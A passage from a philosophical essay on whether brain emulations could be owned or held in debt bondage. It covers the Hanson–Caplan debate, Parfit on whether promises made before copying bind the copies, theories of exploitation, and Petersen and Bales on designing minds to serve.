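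Hanson thinks the packages other than full control don't seem strongly objectionable when they are freely chosen. That depends a lot on the terms of the debt. Suppose an emulation earns 12 a year, pays 10 for its hardware, and starts with a debt of 100 at 3% interest. It can pay 2 a year, but the interest is 3, so the debt grows for as long as the emulation works. By Hanson's figures, about 0.3% of the world's people are slaves today, mostly in forms of debt bondage.

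A lender could also acquire an owner's most important power, which is to stop the emulation. Hanson's 1994 article imagines copies that run out of money and face eviction from their brains and bodies. An emulation that can't pay a debt could therefore lose far more than the house a human debtor may lose. But running an emulation costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so a bankrupt one could instead run at a tenth of the speed for a tenth of the price. Hanson expects poor emulations to slow down in this way while remaining free. A loan that allowed this and had a realistic repayment date would be ordinary debt, whereas a loan that let the lender delete a defaulter would come close to ownership.

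### Hanson and Caplan on whether slavery would pay

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected that *The Age of Em* makes the lives of emulations sound much too pleasant. If only a few humans will be copied, he asked, why not copy the most "robot-like" ones, who serve their employers without complaint? And why wouldn't the creators motivate them with threats of pain and death?

In July 2016 Caplan explained why he expected a large majority of emulations to be effectively slaves. He argued that most people would not see them as human, so the law would not treat them as human either. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests. Caplan thought the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that their employer can't tell how much they can do. With emulations,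 the employer could run a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and then demand the same performance from all the others. Caplan doubted that emulations would be conscious, so he regarded this as a great outcome for humans that would hurt nobody.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that the first people scanned would be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Early scans would destroy the brain, so he argued that these people would either expect decent treatment as emulations or be killed against their will.

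This is a good reason to doubt that the first emulations would start out as slaves, but someone could still enslave them later, and Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery might change. An owner who did so could not appeal to the original's agreement, because a surgeon who was scanned in the belief that her emulation would be free agreed only to the scan.

Hanson's two alternatives also leave out cryonics patients, people whose bodies are kept frozen after legal death in the hope of revival. In 1994 he suggested that many of the first emulations might be such patients. Scanning them would not legally count as killing them. They may have signed a permission decades earlier, perhaps without any idea that someone might own the resulting emulation.

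The two economists disagreed most about motivation. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, wrote that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work, and that nobody motivates the world's few hundred most productive people that way. Caplan replied that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit and built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Caplan thinks that slaveholders offered rewards as well as threats because they knew too little about what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of them, but one who knew exactly what a copy could achieve would rarely have to carry out the threat.

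That assumes the owner is watching. The typical emulation in Hanson's book runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Peter McCluskey calculated in a comment on Caplan's post that a human owner who checked on such workers once a day would see them about once every three or four years of their lives. Owners could use other emulations as overseers, but then somebody would have to motivate the overseers. Hanson adds in *My Caplan Turing Test* that if owners have to put docility ahead of other qualities, rebellions must be frequent and costly, which is a reason to hire free workers instead.

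Hanson also told Gizmodo that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. Suppose an emulation costs 10 to run and produces 11. Its owner can take at most 1, and loses money if ownership makes it a tenth less productive. However, Hanson estimates that wages could be up to four times the cost of hardware. An emulation that costs 10 and produces 40 could become a quarter less productive and still leave its owner 20. Free workers would produce more but keep most of it. As Caplan points out, a worker's ability to quit has a huge effect on who gets the money, so ownership can be profitable even if it reduces output.

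Hanson concluded that debt "should be good enough" for most complex jobs. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found several mistakes in the history behind this conclusion. Hanson had written that slaves were about 10% of the population of the US South, but they were 25% in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also counted indentured servitude as a temporary form of slavery, and Hansen knew of no historian who regards the two as equivalent.

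A third correction concerns debt. Hanson had wondered why slaveholders did not turn their slaves into debtors. He mentioned credit market failures as a possible reason, but thought it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. So the existence of lenders doesn't make it likely that owners will accept debt in place of ownership, because lenders may prefer to finance the owners.

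In the exchange, Caplan showed that slavery would be possible and sometimes profitable, but not that it would be nearly universal, as he had predicted. More importantly for consent, Hanson conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive emulation in an owner's hands "could fill a whole slave sector". According to Hanson, most slaves in history were captured in war, and slave populations usually dwindled until the next war. An owner of emulations would need only one capture or one acceptance. Even if nearly everybody refused on behalf of their copies, one person's agreement could lead to a million owned emulations, all of whom remembered agreeing.

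### Whether a promise made before copying binds the copy

The copy remembers reading the contract, thinking it over and signing it, and the memory feels no different from that of a lease it signed last week. In the book's introduction, Hanson predicts that emulations will feel more grateful to exist than we do, and accept their place in the world more readily, because they remember agreeing to their purpose.

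The memory shows that the copy knows the terms and once found them acceptable, or at least remembers doing so. But the copy also remembers buying the lawyer's painting, which the lawyer keeps in Hanson's example. If that memory doesn't give the copy a claim to the painting, it is hard to see why remembering a promise should by itself oblige the copy to keep it.

An owner could say that the copy is bound because it is the same person as the signer. This is most plausible when the scan destroys the brain and only one copy ever runs, but even then the promise may weaken with time. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares a person's survival to a nation's. Whether medieval and modern England are the same nation depends on continuities that come in degrees, and he thinks the same is true of people, whose memories, intentions and character change over the years. As the connections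 between a person and the earlier self who made a promise weaken, it becomes more plausible that the promise no longer binds them. Saying "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" may not solve this, because one can plausibly reply that people can bind only their present selves.

An owner's case is therefore strongest on the emulation's first day. After about fifteen days, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have lived under the promise for forty years.

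In Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, because he regards his ideals as essential to who he is. In middle age he loses those ideals and asks her to consent. Parfit thinks his wife may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that he no longer exists to release her from it.

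In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that this relies on only half of Parfit's view. If people can bind only their present selves, the young Russian had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. An original who signs away a copy's freedom is in the same position, and perhaps a worse one, since the young Russian and the middle-aged man are at least stages of one human life.

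Beck also shows that Parfit's view has a serious drawback. The wife has changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be bound by her promise, or even by her marriage vows. An owner could reasonably object that if the view releases emulations from their contracts, it also releases everyone else from their mortgages. But one can believe that long promises usually bind and still think that their force depends on what they demand. A mortgage takes part of the borrower's income for a fixed number of years, and the borrower can sell the house, whereas ownership takes all of an emulation's future, including the years when it will have least in common with the signer.

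The claim that a copy is the same person as the original is harder to defend when there are many copies. In his earlier paper "Personal Identity", Parfit argued against the belief that, whatever happens, there must be an answer to whether I shall still exist. He discussed a case in which each half of a person's brain is put into a new body. Two people wake up with the original person's character and apparent memories. They can't both be that person, but Parfit thought that each could have the relation to the original that matters in ordinary survival.

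This suggests that a thousand copies could each inherit the signer's promise without each being the signer, which an owner might welcome. But the owner needs a relation that passes on only the signer's obligations, and the one Parfit describes would carry over the signer's rights just as well. If it is close enough to make every copy answerable for the contract, it should be close enough to give every copy some claim to the signer's savings and to the freedom the signer had when making the promise.

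Perhaps the copy is a successor who inherits the original's obligations as an heir inherits an estate. Parfit allows that it might make sense to inherit our parents' commitments, and that later selves could inherit commitments in the same way, but he adds that most of us don't think our children are bound by ours. Where heirs are legally required to pay a dead person's debts, they usually owe no more than the estate is worth and can decline the inheritance.

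A copy of the lawyer receives her training, which is valuable, so it may owe something in return. But if it owes only the value of what it received, it can eventually pay off the debt. It also matters how many times the creditor can collect. If the lawyer promised twenty years of work and a company then runs a thousand copies, holding each copy to the full promise would give the company 20,000 years of work. Dividing the promise among them would require about a week from each. Hanson's 1994 suggestion that lenders might lend to a family of copies as a whole fits much better with dividing the promise.

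If the copy is instead a new person, the original's signature doesn't bind it. That explains why an original can't sell its copy, but it also seems to free the copy from reasonable debts, such as the loan that paid for its hardware. Investors who expected this would fund fewer copies. They could still get their money back in other ways. A host could charge the copy rent, as a hospital bills a patient who arrived unconscious, or ask it, once it is running, whether it accepts the loan.

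If the copy is the same person as the original, the owner has a promise that weakens over time. If it is a successor, the owner is owed a limited debt, and if it is someone new, the owner can claim reasonable costs. The promise is worth the most to the owner, but it holds only if there is one copy, the original is gone, and people can sell themselves at all.

### An original who stays free

Philosophy Talk's *Parfit and the Selves That Matter* (2023) describes a commuter whose transporter creates a copy on Mars but fails to destroy the original on Earth. Suppose the commuter had promised the transport company a lifetime of unpaid work by whoever stepped out on Mars. The copy would remember making the promise and would have to do all the work, while the original would go on living on Earth as before.

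If the machine had worked properly, the commuter would at least have been giving up what looked like their own future. People who expect to be bound by an agreement have a reason to read the terms carefully and refuse bad ones. An original who expects to stay free has much less reason to do so, and one who is paid to sign has a reason not to examine the terms too closely.

This weakens Hanson's 1994 argument that falling wages would not be bad from the point of view of the emulations that copy themselves a lot. He reasoned that their choice indicates that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, just as parents choose children over a life of leisure. But parents pay for their children, whereas Hanson's lawyer keeps her possessions and her copy starts with none and may owe money. Her choice is good evidence of what she is willing to let her copy endure, and the copy may well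 agree with her, but the copy did not make the choice.

The signature would count for more if the signer did not expect to be the one who stays free. Suppose she believes before the scan that she is equally likely to wake up as the original or as any of a thousand copies. She then puts her chance of staying free at one in 1,001, and will read the contract as someone who will almost certainly have to live under it. But her situation differs from a lottery, where the loser could have won. The copying will always produce one free person and a thousand owned ones, and it is doubtful whether any of the thousand could have been the free one.

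Some burdens on copies seem unobjectionable even though the original escapes them. Emulations in Hanson's book often split off a copy called a spur, which works for a few hours and then ends or retires to a far slower speed. The original gets the benefit of the work without the tedium. A spur usually wants the job done as much as the original does, because it has the same projects and friends. This continuing willingness, more than the original's earlier decision, plausibly makes the arrangement acceptable. If a spur changed its mind partway through and asked to keep running, the agreement made before copying would be a poor reason to stop it.

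An owned emulation works for much longer than an afternoon, so it has far more occasions to change its mind. It also has less reason to remain willing, because it works on someone else's projects.

### Running only the scans that will say yes

An owner who wants every emulation to agree can choose whom to run. Hanson predicted in 1994 that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would have the best chance of repaying their loans. Caplan expects owners to select for docility, as farmers have with animals. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson writes that both expect competition to favour the most productive combinations of people, training and working habits. They disagree about whether those people will be docile.

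Suppose a company examines 1,000 scans, predicts that 50 will accept ownership, and runs only those. If its predictions are right, every emulation it has run will have agreed to its terms. The same would be true if it had predicted that 950 would accept, so we can't judge from this agreement how acceptable the terms are. For that, we need to know how many scans the company rejected.

Selection does not necessarily make anybody's consent invalid. If a monastery admits only people who want to be monks, all its novices will consent, and nobody thinks this undermines their vows. The selected people's reasons for consenting matter more. Hanson expects selection for people who value life even when it is hard, and such a person may accept an owned life because they think it is worth having. Caplan's docile workers might accept it because they accept whatever anyone in authority proposes.

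Varying the offer could show whether someone is responding to its terms or to the person asking. Accepting an owned life worth 20 but refusing one worth −50 shows a response to the terms. If someone accepts both, they are responding to the person asking, and their yes provides little evidence that ownership is good for them. Their consent may also fail the competence requirement if they are unable to refuse. An owner who selected candidates for being unable to refuse could hardly rely on their not having refused.

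The company may also be unable to get a perfect record of acceptance without some emulations refusing first. Interviews and personality tests will sometimes be wrong, so a few of the chosen emulations will say no. To do much better, the company would have to model how a particular brain would respond to the offer. If it modelled the brain in enough detail, it would be running an emulation and asking it. Any instances that refused during testing would be missing from the record only because the company did not count them. Caplan's few dozen trial copies raise the same problem.

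Even accurate selection ensures only that an emulation will agree at the start. It may want to leave after ten years, which is when its lack of a right to leave begins to matter. If the company could select people who would always be happy to stay, it would lose nothing by letting them leave whenever they liked, so ownership is useful to it only if it expects some of them to change their minds.

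## Exploitation that leaves its victim better off, 1996 to 2019

An owner may also want ownership simply for the money. Even if an emulation never wished to leave and nobody had threatened or deceived it, its owner might keep far too much of what it earns. The complaint would then be exploitation, which most philosophers define as taking unfair advantage of someone.

### Wertheimer's competitive price

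Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) is best known for its treatment of deals that both sides accept and gain from. One of his examples, which Rendall repeats, is a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation. The doctor exploits the patient even though the patient gains more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains this with two baselines. The patient is better off than with no operation but worse off than with one at a fair price.

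For Wertheimer, a fair price is the one the same goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where both sides are well informed and neither is under undue pressure. He thought that at that price neither side takes special advantage of the other's poor judgement or particular vulnerability.

John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought that if anchors usually sell for £100, a merchant acts unjustly by charging the captain of a ship in distress £5,000. But a merchant may charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend in a normal year, if the buyers can afford it, because the merchant charges everybody in Dunkirk the higher price and doesn't single anyone out.

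### Dividing 50 a month

Suppose an emulation produces work worth 60 a month and costs 10 a month to run. That leaves 50 to divide.

| Arrangement | Owner or employer keeps | Emulation keeps after paying for hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership, with the owner taking everything | 50 | 0 |
| Equal split | 25 | 25 |
| Free market with few copies and many employers | Close to 0 | Close to 50 |
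| Free market full of identical copies | About 50, or less if competition passes it on to customers | About 0 |

In the last case, pay falls to about 10, because any copy that asks for more loses the job to another copy with the same skills.

So by Wertheimer's standard, the number of copies determines whether an owner exploits an emulation by taking all 50. If copies are scarce, the emulation could have kept nearly 50 elsewhere, and its owner resembles the anchor merchant. If identical copies fill the market, a free emulation would keep nothing either, and the owner is paying the going rate. The free emulation would still have the right to leave. Emulations could demand more pay for contracts without that right, but if even one scan were willing to give it up for nothing, copies of that scan would drive the extra pay to zero too.

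Wertheimer has a reasonable defence against the charge that it is absurd for a standard of exploitation to approve of this. He claimed only that the competitive price may not be exploitative, not that it is just. An employer who pays 10 because everybody pays 10 is not taking advantage of anything about this particular emulation. If the pay is unjust, the fault may lie in who owns the computers rather than in what one employer does.

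Ruth Sample objected that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as the fair one, a complaint Kuyumcuoğlu quotes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*. Sample's example is marriage. Where most men expect their wives to do most of the housework even when both work full time, that arrangement is the equivalent of the market price, and it is still unfair.

Unlike Locke's merchant, who didn't cause the famine in Dunkirk, an emulation's owner can cause the glut by making copies. If one copy could command a wage of 60, its owner can start another thousand and then point out that the market rate has fallen to 10. This counts against the standard, which can't protect an emulation from an owner who can lower the fair price at will. One repair would be to imagine a market with only as many copies as emulations themselves would choose to make. But as Hanson argued, even a few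 people who are happy to be copied cheaply might bring wages down anyway.

The rival standards also have problems when applied to emulations. Sample thinks a fair deal must leave people able to meet their basic needs. An emulation doesn't need food, and 10 a month covers its hardware, so the lowest pay in the table might pass her test unless basic needs include savings or the means to move to another host.

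Under John Roemer's 1982 test, a group is exploited if it would be better off, and the rest of society worse off, were it to withdraw with an equal share of society's property. Emulations that withdrew with their share of the computers would not have to pay anyone for hosting, so they would probably count as exploited even if every employer paid the competitive wage. However, dividing property equally per person is awkward when the members of one group can copy themselves, because a worker who made a million copies would claim a share for each one.

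An equal-split standard is less simple than it looks, because the result depends on what counts as part of the gain. The Encyclopedia describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the total gain and, on an equal-split view, is exploiting the seller. An owner could likewise argue that the emulation, though it gets none of the 50, may have received most of the gain if its continued life counts.

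### Bargaining without a fallback

Bargaining theory was designed to divide gains between people who value them differently, so it might seem able to settle this. John Nash's 1950 solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, where a side's fallback is what it gets if they fail to agree.

If the emulation and its host both get nothing without a deal, and each values every unit of money equally, they split the 50 evenly, because that division gives the highest product of their gains (25 × 25 = 625). If another host would let the emulation keep 30, it gets that 30 plus half of the remaining 20, for a total of 40. An emulation in greater need gets less. If the first few units matter so much to it that its gain grows with the square root of its share, the product is highest when it gets about 17.

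A running instance has a reservation price, which is the least it would accept. If stopping is worth 0 to it and an owned life without income is worth 20, it will accept no income, and would accept even worse terms as long as its life stayed worth living. But the owner decided that refusal would mean stopping. Nash's solution takes the fallback as given, so each side gains by making the other's fallback worse.

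An emulation that nobody has run has no clear reservation price. If never existing counts as 0, the calculation is the same as for stopping. If never existing cannot be assigned a value, the emulation's gain over its fallback is undefined, and there is no product to maximise. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, argued that creating people can benefit them even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Putting the size of that benefit, 20, straight into the formula amounts to entering 0 for never existing, and it doesn't give the emulation an alternative if it turns the offer down.

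### The non-worseness claim

An owner has a simpler defence that needs no theory of fair prices. According to the non-worseness claim, dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them if one has a right not to deal, both sides consent and benefit, and nobody else suffers. Wertheimer formulated the claim but doubted it. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used it to defend people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster, since they do more for the victims than people who stay at home and sell nothing, whom we don't usually blame. Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, describes the same argument in defence of sweatshops. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, summarise the reasoning: if neither side owes the other a benefit, it can't be immoral for them to benefit each other.

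Nobody has to run a scan, and if its holder leaves it on the disk, no emulation exists to complain. If the holder runs the scan as property on terms the emulation accepts, the emulation gets a life worth 20 and the holder gets 50 a month. It is hard to say how that could be worse than not running the scan.

However, the claim's conditions are rarely all met at once for an emulation. Before the first run, the holder has a clear right to do nothing, but nobody exists yet to consent. After start-up the instance can consent, but refusing to deal with it now means stopping it, and the owner's right to do that is disputed. The conditions fit best at restart, when a stranger finds a stored emulation that said before storage which terms it would accept.

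Wertheimer himself replied to the claim by comparing deals to marriage. Nobody has to marry, but people who do ought to share the burdens, and a husband can't excuse an unfair marriage by saying that his wife prefers it to none. Likewise, making a deal creates a gain and a duty to divide it fairly. Brian Berkey notes in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* that many critics of the claim reason this way, looking for something wrong with the deal that would be absent if there were no deal. The reply still applies when the alternative is non-existence, because the duty begins once the emulation is earning money, whatever would have happened otherwise.

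The philosopher Adam Bailey argued in 2010 that an act can be better for others than a permissible alternative and still be wrong. An example in Parfit's *Acts and Outcomes* (1996), in which a stranger is about to lose both arms, supports him. Parfit points out that whether saving one arm is worse than doing nothing depends on whether the rescuer could save both with the same sacrifice. For the owner of a scan, the equivalent of saving both arms is running the emulation and leaving it free. Bailey's reply therefore works for an emulation that nobody had to create, as long as that same emulation could have been free. It is weaker for Kavka's slave child, who couldn't have been free.

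Parfit accepts that a wrong act is worse than a permissible one. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, asks whether this means we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. In his example, a stranger called Bob needs $1,000 for treatment to save his eyesight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. Making this offer seems wrong, and keeping your money seems permissible. But it is hard to believe that you ought to let Bob go blind rather than make him an offer he would gladly accept.

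Horton's solution is to deny that you may keep the money. Bob's labour would be worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could offer him easier work on terms that leave you no worse off than if you had never met. Horton argues that if you can spare someone a serious harm without making anyone worse off or violating any other moral constraint, it is wrong not to. A stranger who finds a stored emulation is in a similar position. The emulation produces 60 and costs 10 to run, so the stranger could run it, take back the 10 and lose nothing. If staying in storage for ever is a serious harm, Horton's principle requires the stranger to offer at least those terms. The principle applies equally to an owner who is about to stop a running instance that produces enough to cover its running costs.

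But the principle doesn't apply to a scan that nobody has ever run, because leaving it on the disk harms nobody. Extending the principle to such scans would also be hard. If people had a duty to create every emulation that could cover its costs, they would have to keep running new copies until the next one could no longer do so.

Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, objects that a deal in which the exploiter breaks even isn't always available. He points to foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, many of whom work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they can't find a new employer within two weeks of quitting. The government probably has no idea which terms for these workers would cost it nothing. This is a good objection to Horton's solution in general, but it matters less for emulations, because a host can work out the cost of running one from an electricity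 bill.

Muñoz instead denies that a wrong act is always worse than a permissible one. He thinks we have prerogatives that permit us to avoid harm to ourselves without making that choice any better. Suppose you would lose your arms whether you rescued one child or two from a collapsing building. You have a prerogative to rescue neither, but not to rescue only one, because rescuing both would do you no further harm. Rescuing only one is therefore wrong, even though it is no worse than permissibly rescuing neither.

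Applied to the owner, this would mean they may refuse to spend 10 a month on hardware but may not own the emulation once they run it. Running the emulation without owning it costs the owner more than running it as property, because they give up the 50 they would have taken. Muñoz's solution works only if losing that profit is not the kind of cost that creates a prerogative, that is, if the owner has no more claim to the profit than you have to Bob's 100 days of labour. If so, the solution still works when the alternative is non-existence, because its objection to ownership rests on a comparison with running the same emulation unowned.

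Not everyone accepts that wrong acts can be as good as permissible ones. Tucker, in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, argues that a forbidden act would then rank morally above a permitted one. Faraci (2025), in *Better but Wrong*, thinks some apparent conflicts of this kind depend on theoretical assumptions that people can reject.

If Tucker is right, a critic of ownership has to say that it would be better never to run the scan than to run it as property. That is much easier to accept than the parallel claim about Bob, who will go blind if you leave him alone, because nobody suffers if a scan is never run. So the non-worseness claim, which looks useful to an owner who creates an emulation, is more persuasive coming from an owner who restarts one.

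### Enough, and a fair share

Rendall thinks that creators owe future people both enough in absolute terms and a fair share. Creators should first minimise the proportion of lives that aren't worth living, then maximise the proportion that are decent, and then ensure fair shares. He also gives existing people priority over new ones. A parent of four children, two of them severely disabled, gets a large pay rise. Spending it on care would give one of the two a decent life, so that three out of four had one. Having five more healthy children would raise the figure to seven out of nine, yet most people think the parent should pay for the care. This priority matters more for emulations, because their owner could improve the average by adding contented copies far more easily than a parent could by having more children.

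Requiring that an owned person have a decent life would rule out many kinds of ownership, but not one in which that person lives comfortably. Rendall's objection to comfortable ownership is that the owner takes more than a fair share. Parents take on a burden in having a child and create a benefit, so they may expect something in return, but Kavka's couple take too much.

Rendall contrasts them with a company that affects only which child is born. In an example from Woodward, two people meet at a chemical plant and have a son, who gets cancer from the plant's pollution. The boy would not have existed without the plant, but Rendall thinks the company can't count this in its favour. People influence who is born all the time, and nobody pays them for it. A broker who picks which of a thousand scans a host will run is like the company, and could hardly demand to own the one chosen. The host,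 who supplies the hardware, has a claim to the cost of the hardware and perhaps to a modest profit.

Rendall works out what is fair by imagining that children could choose between prospective parents. A child would easily find parents who didn't insist on selling it into slavery. He considers the objection that endless potential children would compete to be born, with some offering their freedom or their fingers. He answers that most parents don't want their children's fingers, and that part of what they gain from having children is seeing them flourish. That is plausible for parents, but most hosts would be running emulations for money and would accept whichever emulations demanded the least, so Rendall needs a standard of fairness for emulations that doesn't come from a market.

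His argument about waivers applies better to emulations. Arthur Kuflik imagined 1,000 applicants competing for 10 flats, with tenants allowed to waive their right to a habitable flat. The flats may then go to whoever will put up with the worst conditions. Each successful tenant is glad to have been able to waive the right, but tenants as a group do worse, which is a reason not to let anyone waive it. Likewise, if 1,000 scans compete for 10 servers, each emulation that accepted ownership would still be on the disk if it had refused.

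Unlike a scan that nobody has run, the rejected tenants are real people. Rendall answers that future people as a class still get less than they deserve. But if everyone in the class who ever lives has gained, it is unclear who has the complaint. Emulations in storage have already lived, so this difference does not apply to them. Those that insist on freedom and are passed over lose out just as the rejected tenants do.

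Hallie Liberto's "The Exploitation Solution to the Non-Identity Problem" (2014) also proposes using the concept of exploitation to solve the problem. This approach is attractive because exploitation already includes cases in which someone gains from an act that wrongs them. If a sweatshop owner can wrong a worker who is better off with the job, Kavka's couple can wrong a boy who is glad to be alive.

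One objection is that this replaces one puzzle with another, because anyone who accepts the non-worseness claim will say that the couple act no worse than if they had stayed childless. A second is that the boy agrees to nothing and doesn't yet exist when the couple sign. Wertheimer allowed that a victim of exploitation can be entirely passive, as when someone sells photographs of a person who doesn't know about them, but that person already exists. This second objection has little force against an emulation's owner, who keeps taking 50 a month from a mind that is already running.

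A more serious limit is that exploitation requires the exploiter to gain, or at least to try to. An owner could let the emulation keep the whole 50 and pay for its hardware, but refuse to let it leave. The owner might want only company, or might fear what the emulation would do elsewhere. It is hard to find an unfair share of anything here, but the emulation is still somebody's property.

### Whether an unfair deal makes consent void

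An owner may act wrongly by taking an unfair share without making the emulation's consent void. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that unfair terms alone do not invalidate consent. Lies, wrongful threats and extreme pressure interfere with a person's decision, but a low price does not. He imagines an academic on a good salary who takes an underpaid side job to fund her photography. She understands the offer and could easily turn it down, so her consent is valid even though the wage is unfair.

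Ferguson goes further and argues that valid consent removes the wrong. People may sell their labour at a fair price or give it away, so it would be odd if they couldn't sell it for something in between. His example is a smartwatch worth $75, which he thought of selling to his neighbour for $20 before giving it to her instead. If he is right, an emulation that could donate its 50 to the host could also validly agree to keep none of it, and the host would not wrong the emulation by accepting.

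But someone who donates this month's earnings can keep next month's. Ferguson defends the power to rent out one's labour cheaply, and he notes that on the more widely accepted view nobody can permanently transfer that power to another person. So his argument might excuse a host who pays an emulation nothing beyond its running costs, but it doesn't support refusing to let the emulation leave.

His account of coercion also affects which reply to the non-worseness claim an emulation should prefer. Like Nozick and Wertheimer, he compares a proposal with what morality requires, so threatening not to deal is coercive if one has a duty to deal. If Horton is right that a stranger must restart a stored emulation on break-even terms, then "accept ownership or stay in storage" is a threat to do something wrong, and the emulation's consent is void. Muñoz's reply implies that the stranger acts wrongly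 but was free not to deal at all, so it gives no reason to think the stranger coerced the emulation.

Even when consent is void, making no offer may have been worse. Ferguson discusses Nicholas Vrousalis's case of someone who finds a man in a pit and could rescue him without losing anything. Demanding an extortionate price is wrong, but leaving him there to die is plausibly worse. Similarly, a stranger who restarts an emulation as property may have done better than one who left it in storage.

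Consent can also be void even if the host has done nothing wrong. An emulation might sign a harsh contract with an honest host because its previous owner lied to it about what every other host would charge. The new host did not know about the lie, but should let the emulation reconsider after learning of it.

The two verdicts call for different remedies. If the owner took an unfair share under a valid agreement, the emulation might be owed money, which by the equal-split standard would come to 900 for three years of work. If the agreement was void, the emulation may leave, even if the owner has paid it generously. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends the view that an employer can wrong a worker by a deal that third parties still ought to permit. The obvious reason to permit it is that a ban may leave the worker with nothing. That is a reason to hesitate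 before banning hosts from restarting stored emulations on harsh terms, but it does not justify a court in refusing when a running emulation asks to move to a host that will take it.

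## Minds made to serve and the debt of existence, 2007 to 2026

Although a court could release an emulation that asks to leave, an owner might prefer one that never asks. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) considered whether people may build intelligent robots that want to do the work humans find unpleasant. Everyone he had read on the subject thought this would be a new form of slavery, but he found, to his surprise, that he disagreed.

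His example is a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find an orgasm, and arrives at the house hoping to do the washing. He compares it to a retriever. Retrievers have been bred to genuinely enjoy fetching, and nobody wrongs one by throwing it a stick.

### The Person-o-Matic

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. He starts with a button that combines a couple's DNA and grows an ordinary infant in an artificial uterus. Other buttons make someone immune to the lure of tobacco, someone who loves mathematics, someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy, and finally someone who loves washing clothes. At each step, he asks why pressing this button would be wrong if pressing the previous one was not. He also thinks it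 makes no moral difference whether the machine builds the person from cells or from metal.

Most people will resist the laundry button, and they might object that the launderer lacks autonomy. Petersen answers that everybody starts life with desires they did not choose, and that the launderer could reason its way out of its desire, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating. If it did, making it keep washing would be wrong. Others might worry that willing servants will make people callous towards those who don't want to serve. Petersen thinks people can learn the difference, since they don't expect everybody to like haggis just because some people do.

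A more serious objection is that a life of laundry is a poor one. Petersen asks in reply whom the maker has wronged. Before the maker pushed the button, there was nobody to divert from a better life, and pushing a sculptor's button instead would have produced a different person. This is the non-identity problem again. Petersen allows that it may be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor, because the world then contains less well-being. But if the maker can push both buttons, pushing the launderer's as well just adds another worthwhile life. He argues that if adding worthwhile but imperfect lives were wrong, people ought to stop animals from breeding.

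An emulation's owner can't use this argument as it stands. The launderer has never wanted anything else, whereas an emulation starts with the plans its original formed over a lifetime. Petersen excludes cases in which someone gives an existing person servile desires against that person's will, which he considers uncontroversially wrong. Editing a scan until it loved its owner would come close to that, unless the edits were so drastic that they produced somebody new. An unedited emulation that accepts ownership in order to keep running agrees to serve only because it wants to live.

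Petersen is strongly inclined to think that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of, and that a robot nanny is free to leave. He suggests that customers could still commission robots, just as parents pay an obstetrician without coming to own the baby. If the makers have built what they advertise, the nanny will want to stay, so the freedom to leave need not deter customers.

Petersen is not certain of his conclusion. He sometimes feels something is "ethically fishy" about the buttons he defends, but he gives the feeling little weight because such reactions have often been prejudice.

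In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating servants impairs their autonomy even if they are neither forced nor owned, enjoy the work and may leave whenever they like. A servant that vacuums only because someone wants a clean room, and cooks only because someone wants dinner, hardly governs its own life.

Bales also discusses the defence that such a servant would otherwise not exist. That defence assumes that an act can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. In Bales's counterexample, a husband who thinks his wife should eat something healthier changes her restaurant order while she is away from the table. He may wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. Bales then borrows Doran Smolkin's account, on which creating someone wrongs them if their life will lack some of the central goods people need to flourish. Autonomy is one of these goods, so on this account,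 Kavka's couple wrong the child they create.

It also seems to condemn the enslaved couple who have a child. Bales considers the similar case of parents in an extremely repressive society and answers that having children gives many human lives their meaning, which supports a broad right to have them. There is plausibly no such right to create AIs.

An emulation that accepts ownership to survive still has its own desires, so it is not a willing servant in Bales's sense. It lacks autonomy only because its owner withholds it, and the owner could make it autonomous just by freeing it. The maker of a willing servant built to do laundry might have to rebuild the servant's mind to make it autonomous.

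### A debt that nobody can call in

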